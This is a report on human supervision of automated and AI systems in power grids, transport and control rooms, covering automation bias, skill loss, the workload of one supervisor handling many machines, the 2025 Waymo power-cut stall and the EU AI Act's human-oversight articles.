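The early experiments used scripted aids, but the attention mechanism depends on what the supervisor experiences, not on how the machine works. A machine-learning system that is usually right should therefore produce the same habits. Recent studies of people who work with AI broadly support this, although many of them come from medicine and office work.

EDPS describes an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. EDPS also cites Durham Constabulary, an English police force that introduced an algorithm in 2017 to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers kept the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the algorithm.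 This is weaker evidence of bias, because officers would also frequently agree with an algorithm that was often right.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own. Users have to approve one step after another, and many describe "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced software developers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that, because many AI models learn from human feedback, careless approval could create a feedback loop by teaching a model that bad work is acceptable.

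Much of the position paper's evidence on agents comes from users' own reports. Also, unlike a developer who makes a bad change to a program, a grid operator who disconnects the wrong line usually cannot undo the mistake. The findings are probably most relevant to the desk-based advisory tools that utilities already use. With PJM's HyperQ, for example, the main danger is an error of omission, in which staff gradually stop looking for deficiencies that the tool has not flagged.

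Control rooms are harder to judge from this evidence. Their operators train for emergencies, work in teams and have instruments that don't depend on the AI, all of which could help. But they also have other urgent work during an emergency, when complacency should be worst. Pilots are a closer comparison than office workers, and the older research found both kinds of error among pilots.

Learned systems are also harder to supervise because their failures may follow no pattern that the supervisor can see. With a fixed-rule device, a supervisor can learn what makes it fail, such as a broken sensor, and pay more attention when that happens.

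### Planted test failures

Airports compensate for the rarity of real failures with X-ray software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the picture of an ordinary bag. The software displays a message that it was a test if the screener reports the weapon, and otherwise displays and records the miss. Screeners therefore see many more apparent weapons than passengers carry, and managers can measure how many they catch.

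Laboratory research suggests that practice can help people notice rare events. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Experiments published in 2007 showed that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

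Researchers dispute the size of the original effect. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff repeated a version of the experiment in 2007 but let participants correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Many of the misses had apparently been hasty button presses. Wolfe's group later found that some kinds of rare target remained hard to find even when people could correct themselves, so the effect seems real but dependent on the task.

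Wolfe and colleagues concluded that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, while their ability to tell targets from harmless objects stays about the same. Practice that makes them more willing to report a target will also make them report more harmless objects.

In the base-rate example, suppose a utility adds 99 planted errors to the 10,000 real actions. The supervisor catches about 90 errors, nearly all of them planted, and makes about 100 mistaken objections. Almost half of all objections are now justified, so the supervisor has a reason to take their own doubts seriously. But if the tests also make the supervisor twice as likely to object to correct actions, mistaken objections rise to about 200. The utility then has to handle those objections as well as the tests, all to help catch a single real error.

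Planted failures are also riskier on a grid than at an airport. A screener who reports an imaginary weapon only delays a bag, while an operator who responds to an imaginary overload might disconnect customers. A utility would have to intercept the response before it reached any equipment, suspend the tests during emergencies, and make sure operators never dismissed a real alarm as another test. The method suits advisory software best. The software could occasionally propose a wrong switching step and block it if an operator approved it, which would show the utility how carefully its operators were reviewing proposals.

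Planted failures also give operators some experience of unreliable automation without making the real equipment less reliable. In the 1993 experiment, people stayed alert when the automation's reliability changed every ten minutes, but no utility would want its protective equipment to vary that way.

### Displayed uncertainty and judgement before advice

A machine's confidence scores can direct a supervisor's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. EDPS recommends that both automated decision systems and advisory ones provide them. There is good evidence for this from aviation. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter reported an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with a neural-network aid that advised them on ice build-up. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second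 group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to abandon an initial response that wasn't working.

Confidence scores help only if they are lower when the machine is more likely to be wrong. A learned system can give wrong answers high scores in conditions that were missing from its training data, which may make automation bias worse. A utility should therefore check the scores against actual outcomes, including those in unusual weather and during faults, for which it has the least data.

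Another approach is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's advice. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before they form their own. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs intended to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestions about meals. One design asked people for their own decision first. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

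An operator restoring power after an outage could work this way, choosing each switching step before seeing the software's proposal. If the two differed, the operator would stop and check. But this adds time to every step, and during the morning before the Iberian blackout, operators at one point carried out a switching action every 25 seconds. A utility could save time by asking for an independent judgement only on steps that would be hard to reverse and on a random sample of routine ones.

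## Loss of skill and of understanding when machines do the routine work

Operators can choose a switching step before seeing the software's proposal only if they still know how. People learn this mostly by doing the work, so software that does it for them takes away their practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) turned this observation into the best-known argument about automated control rooms. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants and aircraft, which used conventional automation at the time.

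### Bainbridge's argument

In outline, the argument runs:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance, which are mostly routine.
2. Operators keep the tasks that designers couldn't automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.
3. Taking over in an abnormal situation demands more skill than routine operation.
4. People keep a skill by using it.
5. So automating the routine work deprives operators of practice they need for the work they still have.

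The first two premises describe how engineers often proceed. Bainbridge defends the third by pointing out that when an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so controlling it will take unusual actions. Experiments can test the fourth, which is a claim about memory and skill.

The argument also assumes that routine work is good practice for emergencies, which is often true. Someone who balances supply and demand by hand every day learns how quickly each power station responds, and this helps in almost any crisis. But Europe had never had a cascade of overvoltage trips, so years of ordinary voltage control would not have shown Spanish operators what one looks like, and automating that work would not have deprived them of practice at handling one.

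Bainbridge distinguishes several things an operator can lose, including the manual skill to carry out control actions smoothly. Experienced plant operators move a process to a new level in a few steps, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. An expert who has only monitored the process for years may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

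Operators need to know how a process behaves to work out what has gone wrong and think of a response, but people find such knowledge harder to recall when they rarely use it. Bainbridge was concerned that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

Unlike a lasting skill, awareness of the system's present state is gone after a week's holiday, even for an expert. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine without warning can't do this. However skilled they are, they need longer to diagnose the problem, which leaves less time to act.

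### Which skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which tells pilots what control movements to make) switched off. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer's route to refer to.

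The pilots had lost little of their manual flying skill. While flying the arrival without either aid, they left the assigned course on only one of 48 occasions. They made somewhat more speed and altitude errors than with the autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They controlled the aircraft less reliably when they had to abandon a landing, which is a busier phase of flight.

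The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a navigation error. Nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment, and their errors usually came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

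The researchers also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally announce them. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the faulty altimeter, but five didn't compare it with the working ones, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of them did so at least four times.

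Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills by actively following what the automation does, and lose them by leaving it to run. With only 16 pilots, the evidence is only suggestive, and the causation could run the other way if pilots who find navigation difficult also find it harder to concentrate on. The experiment shows that the pilots could not do these tasks well in the simulator, but it did not measure their earlier performance. The conclusion that they once could do them well rests on their reports of thorough early training.

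Even so, the pattern is worrying for control rooms. Opening a breaker from a computer screen takes almost no dexterity, and most of what a grid operator does in an emergency resembles the tasks the pilots found hard, such as keeping track of a changing situation and recognising a false reading.

The cockpit equipment was conventional. For learned systems, the most discussed evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

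A drop of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients, but the study was observational, so something other than lost skill may have caused the drop. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in about 25 percent of patients, which was also less than they had found without it in the earlier period. Either the AI made up for only part of a real loss of skill, or something else lowered detection both with and without the AI. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose the ability to spot adenomas. The doctors may have kept that ability but stopped searching as hard, which would make this a problem of attention, like complacency.

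### Taking over after a failure

Measuring awareness requires a different kind of test, in which the automation fails and a person has to continue the task. An experiment published in 1995 did this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people. When the expert system failed, participants with a poor grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions. The amount of control they had kept before the failure made a large difference, and those who had left more of the task to the system generally did worse.

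Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of this finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where "DOA" stands for degree of automation. The lumberjack effect is that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails, just as taller trees fall harder. The claim rests on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including the one from 1995. For each experiment, the analysis ranked the conditions by how much the machine did and correlated that ranking with people's results. A correlation of +1 means that results improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means that they got worse with every increase.

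| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

The damage seemed greatest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that included both kinds of automation, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. If this is right, a display that estimates how heavily each power line is loaded harms operators' performance after a failure much less than software that also recommends which line to switch. This is plausible, because people who have to choose an action must first understand the situation. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, since the others of this type didn't measure how people performed when they had to resume the task by hand.

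Other results only partly fit this pattern. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which 30 people divided work with a machine in many different ways. They recovered worst from failures when the machine had been carrying out the actions. Their awareness was better when the machine chose the action, perhaps because they had more time to look around.

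It is also unclear whether the lumberjack effect applies to experts, since only three of the 18 experiments used them. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested for the predicted trade-off with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect. More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results from simple tasks can be used to predict performance in a complex plant.

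Railway research is somewhat encouraging. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, compared three realistic levels of automation by having experienced signallers work in a rail signalling simulation. At the highest level, software set the routes for trains from the timetable. Signallers reported less workload as automation increased, even when trains were running late, and their performance varied least at the highest level. However, the automation kept working during these disruptions, so they did not test whether signallers could run the railway if the software stopped.

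There is decent evidence that people doing simple tasks perform poorly when they take over from a machine that has been making the decisions, but much less evidence about trained crews. A utility shouldn't assume that its operators would avoid this problem, but it has no good basis for estimating how much slower they would be.

Learned systems probably make it harder for an operator to take over. Bainbridge argued that for an operator to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and criteria the operator can follow, at a pace the operator can keep up with, even if this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace where the disagreement began. Many learned systems use no criteria a person could follow, so an operator who takes over has to work out the situation from scratch.

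### RAND's simulations of a grid with many AI users

An operator's understanding of a grid also depends on what other companies connected to it are doing. In RAND's simulations, performance slipped as more operators used AI, which seems relevant here. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) makes clear that the simulations don't show operators without AI being confused by the others' moves, although a popular article by RAND describes them that way.

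The "operators" in this working paper are not control-room staff. They are players in a game, representing companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers. They take turns to choose how much to produce or consume, and all of them lose when supply and demand don't match. Each player picks action *a* with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(T × u) over all the actions considered

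where *u* is the player's payoff and *T* sets how reliably the player picks the best action. Players therefore usually choose well and occasionally choose badly.

Tapia and colleagues represented AI in several ways, and only one caused problems. In that version, players with AI considered every possible action, while players without it considered only actions close to their current one. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns at each level of adoption, from one to twelve AI users of each type. With few AI users, the grid improved steadily towards a good result. As the number of AI users rose, the grid improved faster, but more of the runs then fell into a much worse state.

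This happened because a player with a long list of options occasionally picked one that was both bad and extreme, and the players who moved next often couldn't compensate. A player with a short list could make only small mistakes, which others easily corrected. No player in the model has any understanding to lose, so the simulations are not evidence that AI confuses the people who work alongside it.

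The slide disappeared when the researchers restricted AI users to actions near their current one. The restricted users settled at a worse result than a grid with only a few unrestricted AI users did, but one still far better than the bad state. A regulator could limit how far an automated participant may change its output at once, much as Denmark limits how fast generators can change theirs.

The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its model contains no overloaded lines or cascading failures. The researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on. They tested each advantage of AI separately, so they don't show what happens when players have both a wider choice and better judgement, which is what a utility would hope to buy.

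### The Washington Metro

If automation erodes skill, one remedy is to have people do the work again. Washington's Metro did this for about 15 years, though not to restore skill.

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train under automatic control hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train. Metro detects trains by sending a signal through each section of track. A train's wheels short-circuit the rails and stop the signal from reaching the receiver, so the equipment registers the section as occupied. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a faulty module had produced a stray signal resembling the real one. The section holding the stationary train therefore appeared empty, and the control system commanded the following train to proceed at speed. Its operator applied the emergency brake, but too late.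 The board also blamed Metro for failing to adopt network-wide a test that its engineers had developed after a similar fault in 2005.

The equipment followed fixed rules. The crash doesn't fit Bainbridge's argument very well, because the operator lacked information and time rather than skill. By the time she could see the stationary train, even a perfectly practised driver could have done little.

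After the crash, Metro switched all its trains to manual driving because it couldn't be sure that its track circuits were detecting every train. This only partly solved the problem, since operators still followed speed limits from the same circuits. But a person watching the track now decided when to accelerate, instead of a machine acting on a reading that might be false. Metro then spent years testing and replacing equipment, and a partial return to automatic driving in 2015 didn't last.

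Automatic operation returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the other lines in May and June 2025. This time Metro gave safety as a reason for automation, because it expected fewer trains to pass red signals or overshoot platforms through human error. Federal investigators had counted dozens of red-signal overruns between 2012 and 2016, any of which could have caused a collision or endangered track workers. An operator still rides in the cab and can take over.

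Both decisions were reasonable. In 2009 the sensors were the weakest part of the system, and once Metro had dealt with them, human error became relatively more important. Regular practice did not eliminate that error. During the years of manual driving, Metro's operators drove trains every working day, and some of them still ran red lights. Loss of skill may become a problem later, when those operators retire and their successors have mostly watched trains drive themselves.

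### Practice, simulators and certification

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often they have to take over. Suppose a railway runs trains for 100,000 hours a year and has people drive for 2,000 of them as practice. If people make a serious error once in 10,000 hours and the automation once in 100,000, the practice causes 0.18 extra errors a year. If it also cuts the share of takeovers that operators mishandle from 25 percent to 5 percent, then with 20 takeovers a year it prevents four mishandled ones, which easily outweighs the extra errors.

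If operators have to take over only once in five years, the same practice prevents 0.04 mishandled takeovers a year. It then does more harm than good unless a mishandled takeover is at least 4.5 times as bad as an ordinary error. These numbers are invented, but they show that practice on the real system becomes harder to justify as the automation gets more reliable, even though operators then get less experience of taking over.

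Simulators let trainees make mistakes without hurting anyone. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but trainees need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses. She also considers it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lack.

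The pilots' results support her. Seven of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they handled the instrument faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

The North American electricity sector relies on certification and compulsory training. After the 2003 blackout, NERC called for control-room staff to have at least five days of emergency training and drills a year. Its standards require grid operators to hold a certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and keep through continuing education that includes simulations. Organisations responsible for the limits that protect the grid against cascading failure must also use simulation in their emergency training.

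These rules address the poor preparation that investigators found at FirstEnergy. But exams test knowledge better than they test diagnosis, and the usefulness of a drill depends on the faults it includes. Drills would be closer to the conditions of 2003 if alarms sometimes failed without notice or the software that estimates the state of the grid produced wrong results. Utilities that adopt AI advisers could also hold some drills without them.

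Operators need time or continuous involvement to know what the grid is doing when they take over, and no amount of training can replace that. Bainbridge argues that if a failure can develop within seconds and its consequences would be unacceptable, engineers shouldn't build the process unless they can provide a reliable automatic response. When failures develop somewhat more slowly, operators can use a few thoroughly rehearsed actions to stabilise the system while they work out what has happened.

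Utilities could also measure skill loss directly. Before introducing an AI adviser, a utility could record how well its operators handle a set of simulated faults unaided, then test them every year on new faults of similar difficulty. If some control rooms adopted the adviser later than others, comparing the two groups would help separate the effect of the AI from other changes. The Polish study had no such comparison group.

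## One supervisor for many machines

An operator who has kept every skill can still fail if too many machines need help at once. Automation makes this more likely because it usually leaves fewer people in charge of more equipment. A driverless taxi that needs human advice a few times a day would leave a dedicated adviser idle for most of the shift, so the company gives the adviser more taxis. Much of the money that automation saves comes from sharing staff in this way, and every improvement in the machines is a reason to assign more of them to each person.

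Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to a post by Human Progress (2026), though they have since loosened the rule. Human Progress cites Waymo's ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations themselves. This is a fair inference about ordinary days, since nobody could steer 43 cars at once, but the ratio doesn't show what happens when many cars need help at the same time.

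### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can effectively operate at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is what it takes a person to deal with the robot when it needs attention. Most of this effort is thinking, which is hard to measure, but the simplest version of the formula counts it in minutes:

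Fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect tolerance) ÷ interaction effort

If a robot works alone for 118 minutes and then needs a person for two, fan-out is 120 ÷ 2, or 60.

The formula assumes that the person moves smoothly from one robot to the next as each needs help. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that these are ideal conditions and that the model ignores false alarms. Interaction effort also rises with the number of robots, because the person has to choose which one to help and then work out what is going on around it. Olsen and Goodrich think this second task probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are.

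Neglect tolerance also varies, because it depends on the robot's surroundings as well as the robot. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that crosses a field and stops whenever it meets a tree or a rock. The more obstacles there are, the sooner it stops, so a change in the field affects the neglect tolerance of every robot in it.

### Staffing for an ordinary day

If requests for help arrive at rate r and each takes time t to answer, an average of r × t supervisors will be busy answering them. The number of supervisors must exceed r × t, or the queue keeps growing.

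Suppose 1,000 machines each need help once every two hours, and each request takes two minutes to handle. Requests arrive at 500 an hour, so r × t = 500 × 1/30, or about 17 people. (Dividing 1,000 machines by a fan-out of 60 gives the same answer.) Twenty supervisors are enough. Even if requests arrive at random, the average wait is only about 12 seconds, by a standard queueing formula.

Now suppose that a storm or a power cut makes every machine ask for help every ten minutes.

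| | Ordinary day | Shared disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 500 | 6,000 |
| Supervisors busy if all requests get an answer | about 17 | 200 |
| Requests that 20 supervisors can answer per hour | 600 | 600 |
| Fan-out | 60 | 5 |

If the machines keep working and sending requests while they wait, the backlog grows by 5,400 requests an hour. If each machine stops until it gets an answer, it can't send another request, so the backlog eventually levels off, but by then most of the fleet has stopped. With a fan-out of 5, the 20 supervisors can keep about 100 machines running, while the other 900 wait nearly an hour and a half for each answer.

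The staffing was adequate on ordinary days because the machines had problems at different times. When problems in a large fleet are independent, requests arrive at a fairly steady rate, which is cheap to staff. A disturbance that affects many machines at once removes that independence. It doesn't have to be extreme to strain the staffing, since in this example a 20 percent rise in requests would use up all the spare capacity.

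### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars drive using learned software, but people had set the rule for when the cars request help. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

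Waymo's remote agents advise the cars but do not drive them. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car. A car waiting for confirmation therefore blocked the road until an agent answered, much as Spain's reactors stayed disconnected until someone switched them on.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the episode on 2 March 2026. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire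 that had caused the power cut. The surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach Waymo.

Requests from Waymo's cars rose together because every car that reached a dark signal could send one for the same reason. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the power cut and the number of dark signals, which may be true of the traffic as a whole but doesn't explain why so many of its own cars stopped. The stopped cars then made the problem worse. Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the software and the remote staff both handle each car separately.

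The February staffing figure allows a rough estimate of the wait. If 1,500 cars request help at about the same time and 70 agents do nothing else, each agent has about 21 cars to handle. At an assumed two minutes per car, the last one waits about 43 minutes. The number of agents on duty that day may have been different, and those agents also had other cities to look after.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports him. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adapting them to its current scale.

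### What the company and officials changed

During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving every car information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. At the hearing, it described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Its representatives would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. They also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, although Waymo had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

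The supervisors asked Waymo and city agencies to work with the transportation authority on emergency plans and communication protocols, using a federal grant. City officials also said they expected Waymo to keep its cars out of emergency scenes when told to, as state legislation on driverless cars and first responders provides. Better communication would help a firefighter get a stalled car moved but would not by itself reduce how many cars stall.

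In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven driverless-vehicle companies 14 questions about remote assistance. Senator Markey's office (2026) published the results on 31 March, along with a letter to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the companies disclosed how often its remote staff intervene. Without that number and the time each intervention takes, outsiders can't calculate r × t for an ordinary day, let alone an emergency. The engineer Mary Cummings argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. Requiring companies to report both figures would be a modest first step.

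### Alarm floods

Control rooms had the same problem decades earlier with conventional equipment. Each alarm is meant to get a person's attention, and one fault in a large plant can set off hundreds. Too many alarms can leave operators unaware of what matters, as can having none, which happened to FirstEnergy's operators in 2003.

On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted operations at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a barrage of alarms over the five hours before the refinery exploded. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former HSE inspector, gives details from the regulator's investigation. Alarms came at an estimated rate of one every two or three seconds. Most of the system's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, although many were only for information, so the critical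 ones did not stand out. Several operators did not notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled. In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms. If they had split these evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm.

Besides the alarms, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists as causes a control valve that was shut when the control system showed it as open, displays that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A good overview might have let the operators find the problem despite the alarms.

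HSE recommended that plants make safety-critical alarms distinguishable, limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, and not let ultimate safety depend on an operator's response to an alarm. In 1999 EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, published a guide with numerical targets, which HSE supported. An operator should get no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, and Milford Haven's final rate was about 250 in ten minutes.

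These targets are useful because they include a separate limit for emergencies. A plant that averages one alarm every ten minutes over a year could still overwhelm its operators with alarms on the day of a lightning strike. The emergency target is hard to meet. In a comparison published by HPOG, a human-performance group for the oil and gas industry, peak rates in oil and gas, petrochemicals and power ranged from 180 to 350 alarms per ten minutes.

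### Filtering, safe defaults and reserve staff

Filtering can reduce the number of requests. A control room can remove every alarm that requires no response, and a robotaxi company can recognise that a thousand requests have one cause and answer them together. Waymo's outage information does roughly this by replacing many separate confirmations with a general rule, so people control the cars more in the way planners control a relay.

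But designers write filters for the disturbances they expect. Cars given information about power cuts might still all ask for help after an earthquake, and a mistaken general answer would affect every car that received it. A disturbance can also make the filter fail. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows a guard whichever cameras detect the most movement. In a windstorm, the system keeps showing trees swaying.

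Using AI to filter requests can also hide important ones from the supervisor. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when several AI components work together, their interactions can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output. A supervisor who sees only a summary of 6,000 requests may have a manageable workload but no way of knowing whether the summary left out an important one.

Designers can also make machines safe when a request for help goes unanswered, in line with HSE's recommendation that ultimate safety should not rely on an operator's response. Koopman says that driverless cars generally stop and request help when they are unsure. This is usually a safe default for one car on a quiet street, but 1,500 cars stopping during a blackout can block ambulances. Pulling over is better, but a car in gridlock may have no clear path to the kerb. Engineers therefore need to test what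 happens when the whole fleet uses a default at once. The same applies to the AI controllers that now adjust heating in some commercial buildings. If thousands of them lost their connection and returned to a preset temperature together, each building might be fine, but demand on the grid could jump suddenly.

Reserve staff increase the number of requests a company can answer. In the illustration, it would need at least 180 extra people, who would have nothing to do on ordinary days. It could call them in when needed, but if machines stop while waiting for an answer and the reserves take half an hour to start work, about 850 of the 1,000 machines will have stopped by then. Sharing staff between cities is cheaper and works well when only one city is in trouble, but it fails if a faulty software update reaches every city at once. Reserves would also be out of practice unless the company gave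 them regular work.

If a company can't afford the staff for an emergency, it can run fewer machines. Twenty supervisors with an emergency fan-out of 5 could look after 100 machines, so a cautious regulator might allow only that many, or require the company to withdraw the rest at the first sign of a shared disturbance. Waymo eventually withdrew its cars, after many had stalled. A taxi service can shrink at short notice because most passengers can travel some other way, but a utility can't withdraw its substations during a storm, so it has to make sure beforehand that they can run safely with the few supervisors it has.

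## What the law requires as human oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which Sharma and Pursiainen call the first comprehensive and binding legal framework for AI, will require utilities to assign capable people to supervise some AI systems. It doesn't limit how many systems one person may supervise. It also doesn't cover most of the automatic equipment on a grid, because a relay that only applies a threshold set by an engineer isn't AI under the Act's definition.

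The Act divides the work between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. If a company sells a learned voltage-control system to a utility, the company is the provider and the utility is the deployer.

### What providers have to build

Article 14 is mostly about design. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

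The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Overseers must be able to | Example for a learned voltage controller |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that its training data included no overvoltage cascade |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines | Training that covers automation bias |
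| Interpret its output correctly | Knowing whether "normal" means that voltage is safe or that a sensor has stopped reporting |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reconnecting a reactor that it has disconnected |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Handing voltage control back to fixed-rule equipment |

This list covers knowledge and causal power fairly well but attention only weakly. An overseer can know about automation bias and still miss a failure, as the trained students in Skitka's experiment did when their automated aid failed to alert them.

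The "safe state" is also harder to define for a grid than for most products. If a learned controller stops, the grid keeps running, and something else has to control the voltage immediately. The sensible reading is that the safe state includes whatever takes over, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether the replacement can control the voltage.

### What deployers have to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the utility's duties as a deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Most importantly for control, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority,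 as well as the necessary support".

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement covers more of what went wrong in Ohio during the 2003 blackout than anything in Article 14 does. FirstEnergy's operators had authority but were badly trained, and nobody told them that their alarms had failed. If the software had been high-risk AI under the Act, investigators could have asked whether the company had given its operators the necessary training and support.

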